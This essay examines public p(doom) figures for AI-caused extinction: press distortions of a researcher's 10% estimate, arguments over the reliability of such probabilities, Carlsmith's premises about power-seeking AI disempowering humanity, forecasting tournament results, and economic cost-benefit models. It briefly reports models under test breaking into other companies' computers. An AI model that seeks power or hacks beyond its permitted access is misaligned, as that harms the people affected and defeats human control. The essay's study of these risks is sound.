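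The headline *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) combined several of these changes. It dropped "over" from Hubinger's "over 10%" and attributed the figure to Coxon, who gave the 2030 deadline but never gave a percentage. The article itself attributes each man's words correctly.

Suppose Hubinger meant exactly 10%, and that the danger is the same every year. The chance of extinction by the end of 2030, about 4.3 years after his post, would then be

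1 − 0.9^0.43 ≈ 0.044, or 4.4%.

Keeping the 10% but moving the deadline to 2030 more than doubles the stated risk for the years up to 2030. The exaggeration is probably larger, since someone who thinks present models are low-risk presumably expects most of the danger to come later.

PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* avoided the problem by putting "next 10 years" in their headlines, which means the same as "the next decade" but is much harder to misread. Tom's Hardware added that the figure was slightly below the New York Jets' odds of reaching the playoffs.

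The table compares headlines, summaries and opening lines. Of the reports it covers, only SFist's attached an explicit condition to the number.

| Report | Figure | Deadline | Whose view | Present risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, in Slashdot | Over 10% | Next decade | Hubinger's | Low |
| Sky News, in Gaydio | Over 10% | Next decade | Hubinger's | Low |
| Outlook India | Over 10% | Next decade | Hubinger's | Low |
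| SFist, by Maxwell | 10% | 10 years | Hubinger's | Low |
| Tom's Hardware | Over 10% | 10 years | Hubinger's | Not mentioned |
| CBS News | Over 10% | None | One researcher's | Not mentioned |
| Axios, first report | Over 10%, in a quotation | "This decade", then "next decade" | Three researchers' | Not mentioned |
| Axios, by Scribner | "Non-zero" | Next decade | "AI researchers" | Not mentioned |
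| Scripps News, by Brown | None | "Within the decade" | People in the industry | Not mentioned |
| Auton AI News, by Chen | 10%, then over 10% | 2030, then next decade | Coxon's, then Hubinger's | Not mentioned |

Leaving out the low present risk makes the warning more frightening, because readers may think it applies to the chatbot on their phone. The Alaskan radio station 650 KENI went further. Its headline, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026), omitted the percentage and gave the deadline only as "soon", though the summary included both. Axios made the opposite error by telling readers that nobody was warning of "an imminent high-level threat", even though the same article quoted Marks on the next few years.

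### From a researcher to a company

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, called Hubinger a "serving executive" who had spoken "unprompted", but he leads a research team and was replying to a colleague. Stanciuc also overstated what he said about Anthropic's work. He had written that the company does not *yet* have a plan and is not *clearly* on track to get one. She quoted his exact words, but then paraphrased them as saying that Anthropic has no plan and is "not on a path to finding one".

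*Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, quotes the post in full, but its title attributes the post to Anthropic instead of Hubinger and calls it a threat. Hubinger was describing an accident he hopes to prevent, not stating an intent to cause one. Newport also writes that the researchers "declared that they have no interest in stopping", but Marks had said that the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

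Newport then interprets Hubinger as talking about existing language models that are linked to hacking tools and left to run for days without supervision. This reading is doubtful, because Hubinger's concern was future systems that improve themselves. Newport thinks companies could simply stop developing the systems he describes without losing much. That may be good advice about the hacking incidents of the summer, in which models under test broke into other companies' computers.

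### The authority of a percentage

Some critics objected to Hubinger giving a number at all. *The contagion of fear* (Cantrill, 2026) opens with Bryan Cantrill confessing to a prank he played as a student. In the week before finals, he and some friends ran into a crowded computer lab and announced that a virus was spreading. People yanked out cables and lost their work, and some refused to believe the pranksters when they owned up. Cantrill, now an engineer who builds computers, concludes that experts must be most careful when they raise an alarm, because the public has to trust them about technology it can't understand. He warns that once enough experts are frightened, the number of them "becomes its own kind of evidence".

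The comparison is imperfect because the students knew there was no virus, whereas Hubinger seems to believe what he wrote. Cantrill also says that Coxon claimed the 10% and Hubinger then agreed, and spends much of the essay criticizing Coxon's lack of expertise in bioweapons and infrastructure. That criticism is aimed at the wrong person, though it would apply to Hubinger too. The BBC pointed out that Hubinger did not explain how AI would kill everyone.

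The software engineer Jake Gold correctly attributes the figure to Hubinger in his response, *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). He argues that most people who hear "10%" from an "alignment science lead" will assume that it is an expert estimate based on evidence. Epidemiologists in the Covid pandemic had earlier outbreaks to study, but nobody has anything similar for extinction by AI. Gold adds that Hubinger left college in 2019. But inexperience can't be the main problem, since Hinton has studied neural networks for decades and gives a figure of 10 to 20%.

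Gold doesn't object to people warning about AI, but wants them to leave out the made-up probability. Coxon had left it out, yet Chen's headline and Cantrill's essay still credited him with Hubinger's 10%. Because he gave no number, readers also had to guess whether "could kill us all" meant a chance of one in three or one in a million.

### Fear marketing, or an old opinion

Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to go public. Nolan reported that it hoped to list as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Many people therefore saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or what Axios called "a calculated dose of fear marketing". The theory behind the marketing explanation is that a product powerful enough to end the world must be worth a lot of money, and that frightened governments will pass rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Ball's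 *Prospect* article, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the extinction story one that the industry itself has imposed.

The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the UN on AI, told the BBC that some of it could be "PR and marketing". But she also wondered why anyone would want to say such a thing, and said she would plead with investors to stay away from a company with those values. Her second reaction shows the weakness of the marketing theory, because telling investors that the product may kill them, and that the company has no plan to prevent it, risks putting them off buying shares.

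Coxon's motives are easier to defend. According to paddo, he left Anthropic before his first shares vested. Sceptics found that *The Wall Street Journal* had published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, and that three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. The timing suggests that he planned the publicity, as people who resign in protest often do, but not that Anthropic planned it.

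The main defence of Hubinger is that he said openly what people in the field had thought for years. Axios cited Hinton, Musk and Amodei, and reported that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly "spooked" in private conversations over several months. The software engineer Sean Goedecke explains why someone with such fears might keep working on AI. He says many researchers expect the first superintelligence to stop all rival projects, so they want to build it themselves and make it safe.

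This evidence makes it likely that Hubinger was sincere, but it doesn't make the 10% figure more accurate. It is also stronger evidence for the worry than for the number, since Clark had said only "non-zero" and Amodei's 25% was for a vaguer outcome. Sincere warnings can also serve as marketing, because a company may hire people who believe its product is dangerous and still gain from the attention. *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) argues that the suspicion itself showed how little the public trusts anyone in the industry.

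### What Anthropic and politicians did with it

Anthropic declined to comment to the BBC on the posts. According to paddo, it told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". That statement neither confirms nor disputes the figure. On 12 September Amodei published an essay in favour of slowing AI development without halting it. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Jacob Coxon had given no number, so Amodei was not endorsing Hubinger's figure.

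As of early December 2026, Hubinger seems not to have published an explanation of the 10%. His remark about present models comes closest, but it leaves open whether the figure includes people deliberately using AI to kill everyone, and how much effort he assumes governments and companies will put into prevention.

Within a day, on 9 September, Darren Jones, a British politician and former minister, cited his words in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD. Jones called for a multinational treaty on AI and wanted Burnham to raise it at the G7 and G20.

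In Washington, politicians responded more to Coxon. Senator Ted Cruz called Coxon's thread "scary as hell", according to paddo. Senator Bernie Sanders, who was already drafting a bill to pause AI development, arranged a briefing for senators on its "extraordinary dangers". When Sanders asked two Chinese experts about the risk of extinction, he quoted Hinton's figure.

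## Can anyone give a meaningful probability of an event that has never happened?

Gold objected to Hubinger's 10% figure on the grounds that nobody has earlier cases to study. Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor, had already developed that objection into a full argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), which argues that governments should not rely on any of the published estimates.

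Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to researchers forecasting extinction as an academic exercise or companies using the forecasts privately. They worry about a government restricting what people may do, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, based on a probability it can't justify to the people affected. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence. A forecaster could support a probability with a count of similar past events, a theory from which the probability follows, or a record of good forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can offer any of these for extinction by AI.

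### Nothing to count and no theory

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment. Philip Tetlock has pointed out that although no country had left the euro, a forecaster could still compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations or with countries leaving other international agreements.

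People have tried to estimate the chance of extinction by AI from the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or keep control of it, which is what forecasters are most unsure about. Counting the deaths that AI has caused so far would not help either. The blogger titotal writes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that such a count would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but only from present technology.

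With a good theory, a forecaster can estimate the probability of an event that nobody has seen. Astronomers, for example, have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help researchers estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable model of technical progress and government. Some researchers assume that human-level AI would need about as much computing power as a brain, but even if they are right, they can't infer from this whether people would lose control of it.

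A reader who commented on the essay saw another difference: an astronomer can work out the risk by assuming that nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, but AI wouldn't exist without human action. The commenter also argued that forecasters seem to imagine companies making their systems more powerful without making them safer, even though a company that wants to sell a product has to make it do what customers ask. Forecasters can state how much effort they assume, as Christiano did for an AI takeover, so the commenter goes too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here.

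### Can a track record help?

Without data or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgment. Hinton has described his own figure as a gut feeling, and Narayanan and Kapoor call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". People trust forecasters who have often been right, but it is very hard to build up such a record on extinction.

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 10% per decade and another puts it at 0.1%. Ten years pass and everyone is still alive. The first forecaster had given that outcome a probability of 0.9 and the second had given it 0.999, so the evidence favours the second by

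0.999 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11,

or 1.11 to 1. A reader who began by thinking that either could equally well be right would now give the second a 53% chance and the first 47%. It would take 29 safe decades in a row to bring the odds to 20 to 1. An extinction would favour the first forecaster by 100 to 1, but nobody would be left to give them credit for it.

Testing the same people on other rare events is also difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is identical except that they never give a probability below 1%. The second forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under a standard logarithmic scoring rule, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate, each would have to answer around 100 million questions before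 the better forecaster had a 95% chance of scoring higher. They conclude that nobody could ever detect the exaggeration.

That number depends heavily on the setup. If both people answered the *same* questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and most of the luck would cancel out. About a hundred thousand questions would then be enough, or about a thousand if all of them concerned events that rare. That is a lot of questions, but not impossibly many. The more serious problem is that a forecaster who did well on a thousand floods and plane crashes might have no special insight into superintelligence.

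### The case for giving a number anyway

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks people should give probabilities even for events that can happen only once. In the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), he starts by noting that people accept it when an engineer calls a human landing on Mars by 2050 "very unlikely". But the same phrase also covers reaching Pluto by then, and reaching the Andromeda galaxy, which would require new physics. Distinguishing between these cases takes more terms, and percentages provide a hundred in a clear order.

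Critics often complain that a percentage implies more knowledge than the speaker has. Alexander replies that heads has a 50% chance both for a fair coin and for a coin you know is biased, if you have no idea which way. You know much more about the fair coin, but the percentage describes only how likely each outcome is. People can ask the speaker separately how much evidence they have.

Alexander also describes Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record. If the team gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, an oil trader will do better in the long run by using that number than by picking one at random. Alexander thinks such a number should be called the chance of the event, and jokes that anybody who disagrees can call it a "shmrobability".

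This is a good defence of Samotsvety's 17%, because the team's forecasts can regularly be checked against events, but a weaker defence of Alexander's own 20% for AI destroying all humans before 2100. He accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about politics, but still thinks a number is the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

Alexander's most doubtful claim is that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. That depends on how the person divides up the possibilities. With two outcomes, doom and no doom, each gets a half, but with three, such as doom, little change and great prosperity, each gets a third. Still, most people find 50% absurd as a starting point, and Alexander is right that this shows they know something, for example that no earlier technology has destroyed the world.

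Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him. They accept that a credence about a unique event can make sense, and that forecasts of extinction might one day be good enough to use, but they deny that governments should act on current forecasts.

Grace's answer is that governments act on guesses anyway. A government that leaves AI companies alone is acting as though the danger is small or distant, and one that stops them is acting as though it is large. Either government is still guessing if it refuses to name a probability, and its guess is then harder for other people to criticize.

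Narayanan and Kapoor make such guesses themselves. They write that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). Another commenter asked how they could be so confident if nobody can estimate the risk. They also say Lina Khan's 15% is about a thousand times the level they would comfortably call optimistic, which implies a limit of around 0.015%.

They discuss at length why forecasters might exaggerate the danger, but set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate it. They justify this by arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof. That may be a good rule for making laws, but it is a bad one for estimating risk, because correcting errors in only one direction biases the estimate in the other.

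### Carlsmith's six premises

A forecaster who can't count past cases can still divide the question into steps and give a number for each. Bengio used two steps, and Joseph Carlsmith used six in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith was then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion.

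Each of his credences assumes that all the earlier premises are true, and all six have a deadline of 2070.

| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
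| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

Carlsmith explains most of these numbers in some detail. For example, he gives the fifth premise only 40% because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from all of humanity losing power. Readers who disagree with a step can substitute their own number. Someone who is certain that people will be able to build such systems by 2070, but otherwise agrees with him, would get 7.9%.

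Small changes in the inputs change the result a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five credences raises the answer to 12%, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to 1.8%. Few people can reliably tell whether they are 40% or 50% confident of something. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates gave results from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which arguments he had in mind.

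In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He did not say in the notes announcing the change which premises he had revised. He could have reached the new figure without changing his mind much about any of them, since raising the probability of each of the first five by less than ten percentage points would be enough.

The 5% also omits some routes to disaster. A company might release a dangerous system by accident, or scientists might build one out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. In either case one of the premises would be false, but the catastrophe could still happen. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two. He excludes cases where people use AI to seize power, so his figure is not a p(doom) for every danger from AI.

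Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thinks that dividing the argument into so many steps makes the answer too low. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so each extra step tends to lower the final probability. If they gave every step 50%, three steps would give 12.5% and six about 1.6%.

Carlsmith had tried to guard against this with a shorter version of the argument. It asks whether people will be able to build such systems, whether safe ones will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and whether the dangerous ones will then cause an existential catastrophe. His answers were 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. This is only a weak check on the 5%, because he had tried to make the two sets of numbers consistent. Soares answered the same three questions in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*:

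0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.77, or 77%.

Carlsmith replied that some conclusions do depend on several separate things being true. At the very least, AI has to arrive and people have to fail to control it. He also argued in his report that people who estimate the final probability directly can easily forget how many things have to go wrong. Both men have a point, and neither a long chain of estimates nor a single guess is free of bias.

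Comparing their answers to each question is more useful than deciding which total to believe, because the totals of 5% and 77% don't show where they disagree. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's 85% for the first question and kept his other two numbers, his total would rise only from 4.6% to 6%. Most of their disagreement is therefore about how hard it is to make such systems safe and what happens if people fail.

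In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a contest about AI forecasts, Bates argues that averages mislead when an estimate multiplies numbers that could be wrong by several orders of magnitude, because a few very high results dominate the mean. Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but prefers to show the whole distribution, in which the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

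Showing the distribution is more informative, but people still need an average if they have to bet. Suppose someone thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%. Half of their distribution is close to zero, but the probability they would use to bet on the event is the average, about 5%.

### The forecasting tournament of 2022

If people disagree because they have heard different arguments, a long discussion should bring their views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had a proven record on shorter-range questions, and 89 experts, most of whom specialized in particular dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

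Participants made forecasts, then discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons. The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so it offered bonuses to those who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted what other participants would say. Narayanan and Kapoor think the resulting numbers are little more than guesses, but they call the project the most elaborate and well-executed exercise of its kind.

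Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the figures for all causes, and Narayanan and Kapoor give those for AI:

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. Disempowerment did not count, so the 3% cannot be compared directly with the 5% from AI Impacts' surveys.

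The AI experts' median for extinction by AI was about eight times the superforecasters', but the two groups overlapped. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median, and another quarter gave 12% or more. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more. The institute's experiment with "1 in X" answers is another reason not to treat a figure like 0.38% as precise.

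The institute reports that few people changed their minds after months of argument, even among the most active participants. Karger and colleagues write that this would be puzzling if people had been methodically weighing the evidence. They think it more likely that participants looked for support for what they already believed, since there was little risk that events would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which fits that explanation. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

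The tournament's format may have been partly to blame. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement described hastily written notes, feedback that often took more than a week to arrive, and teams of mostly anonymous usernames. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to have been to an effective altruism meetup (42% against 9%), so the tournament may have attracted experts who were already worried. Better conversations might have changed more minds, but the gap clearly wasn't just due to one side not having heard the other's case.

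It did not come mainly from different expectations about when powerful AI would arrive, either. In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Among the superforecasters who replied, the median was 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction by AI without that assumption. Among the 20 or so AI experts who replied, it was 6%, compared with 2%. The experts' figure was still six times the superforecasters', down from nine times. (The question with the assumption covered extinction from any cause, so the comparison is approximate.)

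### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The tournament also included questions with earlier deadlines, and by mid-2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. AI had advanced faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters were further off:

| What happened in AI | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
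|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The olympiad result alone favours the experts by nearly 4 to 1 (8.6 ÷ 2.3), whereas a safe decade could favour one of our two imaginary forecasters by only 1.11 to 1. Forecasters can therefore learn far more from questions about the next few years than from waiting to see whether humanity goes extinct. But an olympiad result is mostly evidence of how fast AI is improving.

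The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all the questions. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which put their forecasts closer to the outcome on AI but further from it on hydrogen.

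Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that existing trends would continue. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason to prefer a group's median to one famous person's number on short-range questions. On extinction, Narayanan and Kapoor object that the whole group may share a bias that averaging can't remove.

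People worried about AI could reasonably cite these results as a reason for the superforecasters to raise their 0.38%, but the results do not show that 3% was right. A forecaster might have given a low probability because they doubted that AI would improve quickly, or because they expected it to improve but thought people would keep it under control. The results are evidence against only the first view. When the superforecasters assumed that general intelligence would arrive by 2070, their median rose only to 1%. Similarly, complete certainty about the first premise in Carlsmith's calculation raises the answer only from 5.1% to 7.9%.

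The institute also found no significant correlation between individuals' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of any long-term risk, though with so few questions it could have missed a weak one. For now, the opinions of the tournament's most accurate forecasters can't settle how likely extinction is.

More results will come in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

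### Estimates that other people can use

Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind their numbers. Carlsmith meets that standard by setting out six premises instead of giving only a bare "5%", and the premises are useful even to someone who rejects all his credences. A sceptic can say which step is wrong, and a later reader can update one number without starting again, as with Bengio's calculation.

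Conditional estimates are still meaningful for the same reason. Someone who thinks people are very unlikely to be able to build such systems by 2070 can reach a much lower figure than Carlsmith's without disputing any of his beliefs about safety.

Ranges help too, if people take both ends seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One of their commenters agreed, but asked for policies that would also be good if the risk is high. A government can't use Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% to decide how much to spend, but the range rules out treating the 5% as a measurement or making a decision that depends on the difference between 5% and 3%.

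A forecaster can also say what would change their mind. In a project after the tournament, a group of worried experts worked with a group made up mainly of superforecasters. The experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the other group put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other, but they looked for the questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their estimates the most. They expected the answer to one of the best of these questions to narrow the gap of about twenty percentage points by about one.

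## What do the figures do in public argument?

The forecasters in that project compared their numbers to find out where they disagreed. In public, people mostly use a p(doom) to persuade, and how accurate it has to be depends on what they are arguing for. A figure too rough to set a budget can still show that some experts are worried.

### The plane that half its engineers distrust

Harari, Harris and Raskin opened their March 2023 *New York Times* essay by asking readers to imagine boarding a plane when half of its engineers think there is a 10% chance that it will crash and kill everyone on board. Hardly anybody would get on. The three writers accuse AI companies of racing to put all of humanity on that plane.

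The inference is that the people who build a machine know best whether it is safe, so if half of them see a 10% chance of disaster, nobody should use it until its builders make it safer. The exact number hardly matters. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day, so there would be 10,000 crashes a day if one flight in ten crashed, and still 100 if one in a thousand did. Passengers would stay at home either way, so even someone who thinks the engineers exaggerate the risk a hundredfold should refuse to board.

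The obvious objection to the aircraft comparison is that AI researchers estimating the risk of extinction have no equivalent of the aircraft or its crash record. An aircraft engineer who gives a 10% chance of a crash can point to stress tests and decades of accident reports, and passengers take engineers seriously because they normally have evidence like that. Many of the AI researchers who answered the survey had also barely thought about the question.

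Campaigners can reply that not knowing whether a plane is safe is itself a reason not to board. Regulators require a manufacturer to show that a new aircraft is safe before it carries paying passengers, even if nobody has shown that it will crash. Few people would board if the engineers said they had no idea whether it was safe.

This is a good reply, but it makes the 10% unnecessary, because the argument is now about who has the burden of proof. Aviation regulators put it on the manufacturer, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on anyone who wants to restrict what others do. A survey of researchers can't settle which rule suits AI. The first aeroplanes had no safety record either, but a few test pilots could take the risk on everyone else's behalf. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), Andrew Leigh, a member of the Australian government, gives a reason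 to be stricter about extinction: people can rebuild after a war or a pandemic, but not after extinction.

Leigh compares advanced AI to a bridge that halves everyone's travel time but has a tiny chance of collapsing with all of them on it. This is fairer than the plane comparison because it includes a benefit. A passenger who distrusts one plane can take another, but a patient who will die without an operation might accept a 10% chance of crashing on the way to the only hospital that performs it. Some people would likewise accept a considerable risk to get AI that could cure many diseases. But AI companies would be deciding for everybody, while the patient is risking only one life.

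### Is anyone in AI worried?

As Grace points out, the 2023 survey disproves the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. A rough figure is enough to disprove it, because the claim would be false even if only one in ten of the researchers who gave high answers meant them.

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones cites the survey's medians of 5% and 10% but concludes from them only that experts take the danger seriously. Jones assumes a risk of 1% in the calculations.

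Other economists have been less careful. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, explain p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and, citing PauseAI's list, put Paul Christiano at about 50%. Christiano gave 20% for most humans dying, which is still not extinction. They and Leigh also quote the philosopher Toby Ord as putting the chance of extinction within about a century at one in six, but his figure covers every existential catastrophe, including those that people survive. These mistakes matter little if the aim is to show that well-informed people are worried, but they would matter in a calculation.

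### How much is a small risk worth?

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. By that standard, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than GDP per head.

Jones's main calculation counts only people alive now. It therefore avoids an old complaint that arguments for preventing extinction can justify spending any amount to avert even a minuscule risk, if trillions of future lives are at stake. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* calls this kind of argument "mathematical blackmail". Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without relying on the value of those future lives.

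Jones considers a scenario with a 1% chance that AI causes extinction at the end of the next ten years. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. On these assumptions, he calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to limit deaths from Covid-19.

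| Risk of extinction over the decade | Best annual spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 10% | About 40% |

Jones gives the first four results, and the last comes from putting 10% into the same equation. A risk ten times as high therefore justifies about two and a half times as much spending. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Even a hundred times that would be less than 0.01% of the world's GDP. For now, a government would have to spend far more whether it put the risk at 1% or 10%.

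The choice between 0.1% and 1% matters more, because under Jones's equation the best amount to spend is zero if the risk is below about 0.24% per decade. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI was 0.38% by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 0.05% per decade, too low to justify any spending in this model. The AI experts' 3% is about 0.4% per decade, which would justify spending about 5% of GDP. But the model may undervalue spending on small risks. If a few cheap measures would remove much of the danger, they would be worth buying even if the risk were 0.1%.

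Whether to build the technology at all is another matter, and here 1% and 10% can lead to opposite decisions. Jones (2024), in *The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-off chance of killing everyone. Jones makes a common assumption about how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. In the model's units, the future is then worth 325 without AI, and about 341.7 with AI if nobody dies. Allowing for the risk gives

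0.99 × 341.7 = 338.3 at a risk of 1%, and

0.90 × 341.7 = 307.5 at a risk of 10%.

The gamble on AI is worth taking at a 1% risk of doom but not at 10%, and the break-even point is 4.9%. If extra money loses its value more slowly as people get richer, the break-even point is 35%. If AI would also halve the death rate, it rises from 4.9% to 29%, because people who are already rich gain more from living longer than from having more money. Two people with the same p(doom) of 10% can therefore disagree about whether to go ahead.

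Growiec and Prettner make the same assumption as Jones about how quickly extra money loses its value to people, and they expect AI to bring even faster growth. But they conclude that humanity should build such an AI only if the risk is below one in 100,000, a limit several thousand times lower than Jones's. The limits differ mainly because the models leave different amounts of room for life to improve. In Jones's model, people today lack one seventh of the greatest well-being that money could give them. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people lack only about one part in 47,000, so they have almost nothing to gain from building the AI. Nobody has measured how much room is left, and it affects the answer far more than the choice between 1% and 10% does.

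Under assumptions more favourable to AI, Growiec and Prettner find that people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Their formula gives about 19% for a 1% chance. These percentages are the most people should be willing to give up for safety, not estimates of what it would cost or whether anyone could buy it.

In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), the same two economists argue that a higher p(doom) does not always strengthen the case for spending, because a greater threat of extinction can weaken the incentive to prevent it. In their earlier model, a constant background risk of extinction works like impatience, because people who may not be around later have less reason to pay for later benefits.

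### A password for the worried

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King argues that people who are worried about AI should stop using the term because it is ambiguous, persuades nobody, and has become a sign of group membership.

Most people seldom hear anyone put an explicit probability on an opinion, and many also find the idea of AI killing everyone strange. King thinks the combination gives them two reasons to stop listening. Opponents call the number made up, and the conversation turns to the philosophy of probability. Campaigners persuaded the world that nuclear war and climate change were dangerous without relying on such numbers. King suggests saying "It's risky" or "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology" instead.

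Critics complain that p(doom) has become a shibboleth, a password by which members of a group recognize each other. If a high number shows that you belong, you have a social reason to give one. King remembers someone joking on Twitter that too low a p(doom) could get you barred from the effective altruists' "cuddle pile". Outsiders can use the label "doomer" to dismiss the whole group whenever one member argues badly.

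One commenter replies that believing AI may well kill everyone identifies someone with a group much more strongly than using the term "p(doom)" does, and is easier to mock. Field found two camps among AI experts without asking them for a p(doom), so the division doesn't depend on the term. King answers that people often react to phrases more than to ideas, citing people who reject the label "effective altruist" but still try to give to effective charities.

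Another commenter points out that people can respond to "It's risky" by saying that every technology is risky and we are still alive. That reply is hard to answer without saying how large the risk is. King agrees that a number is fine at that point, because the other person has raised the question. They disagree more about who should mention a number first than about whether to give one.

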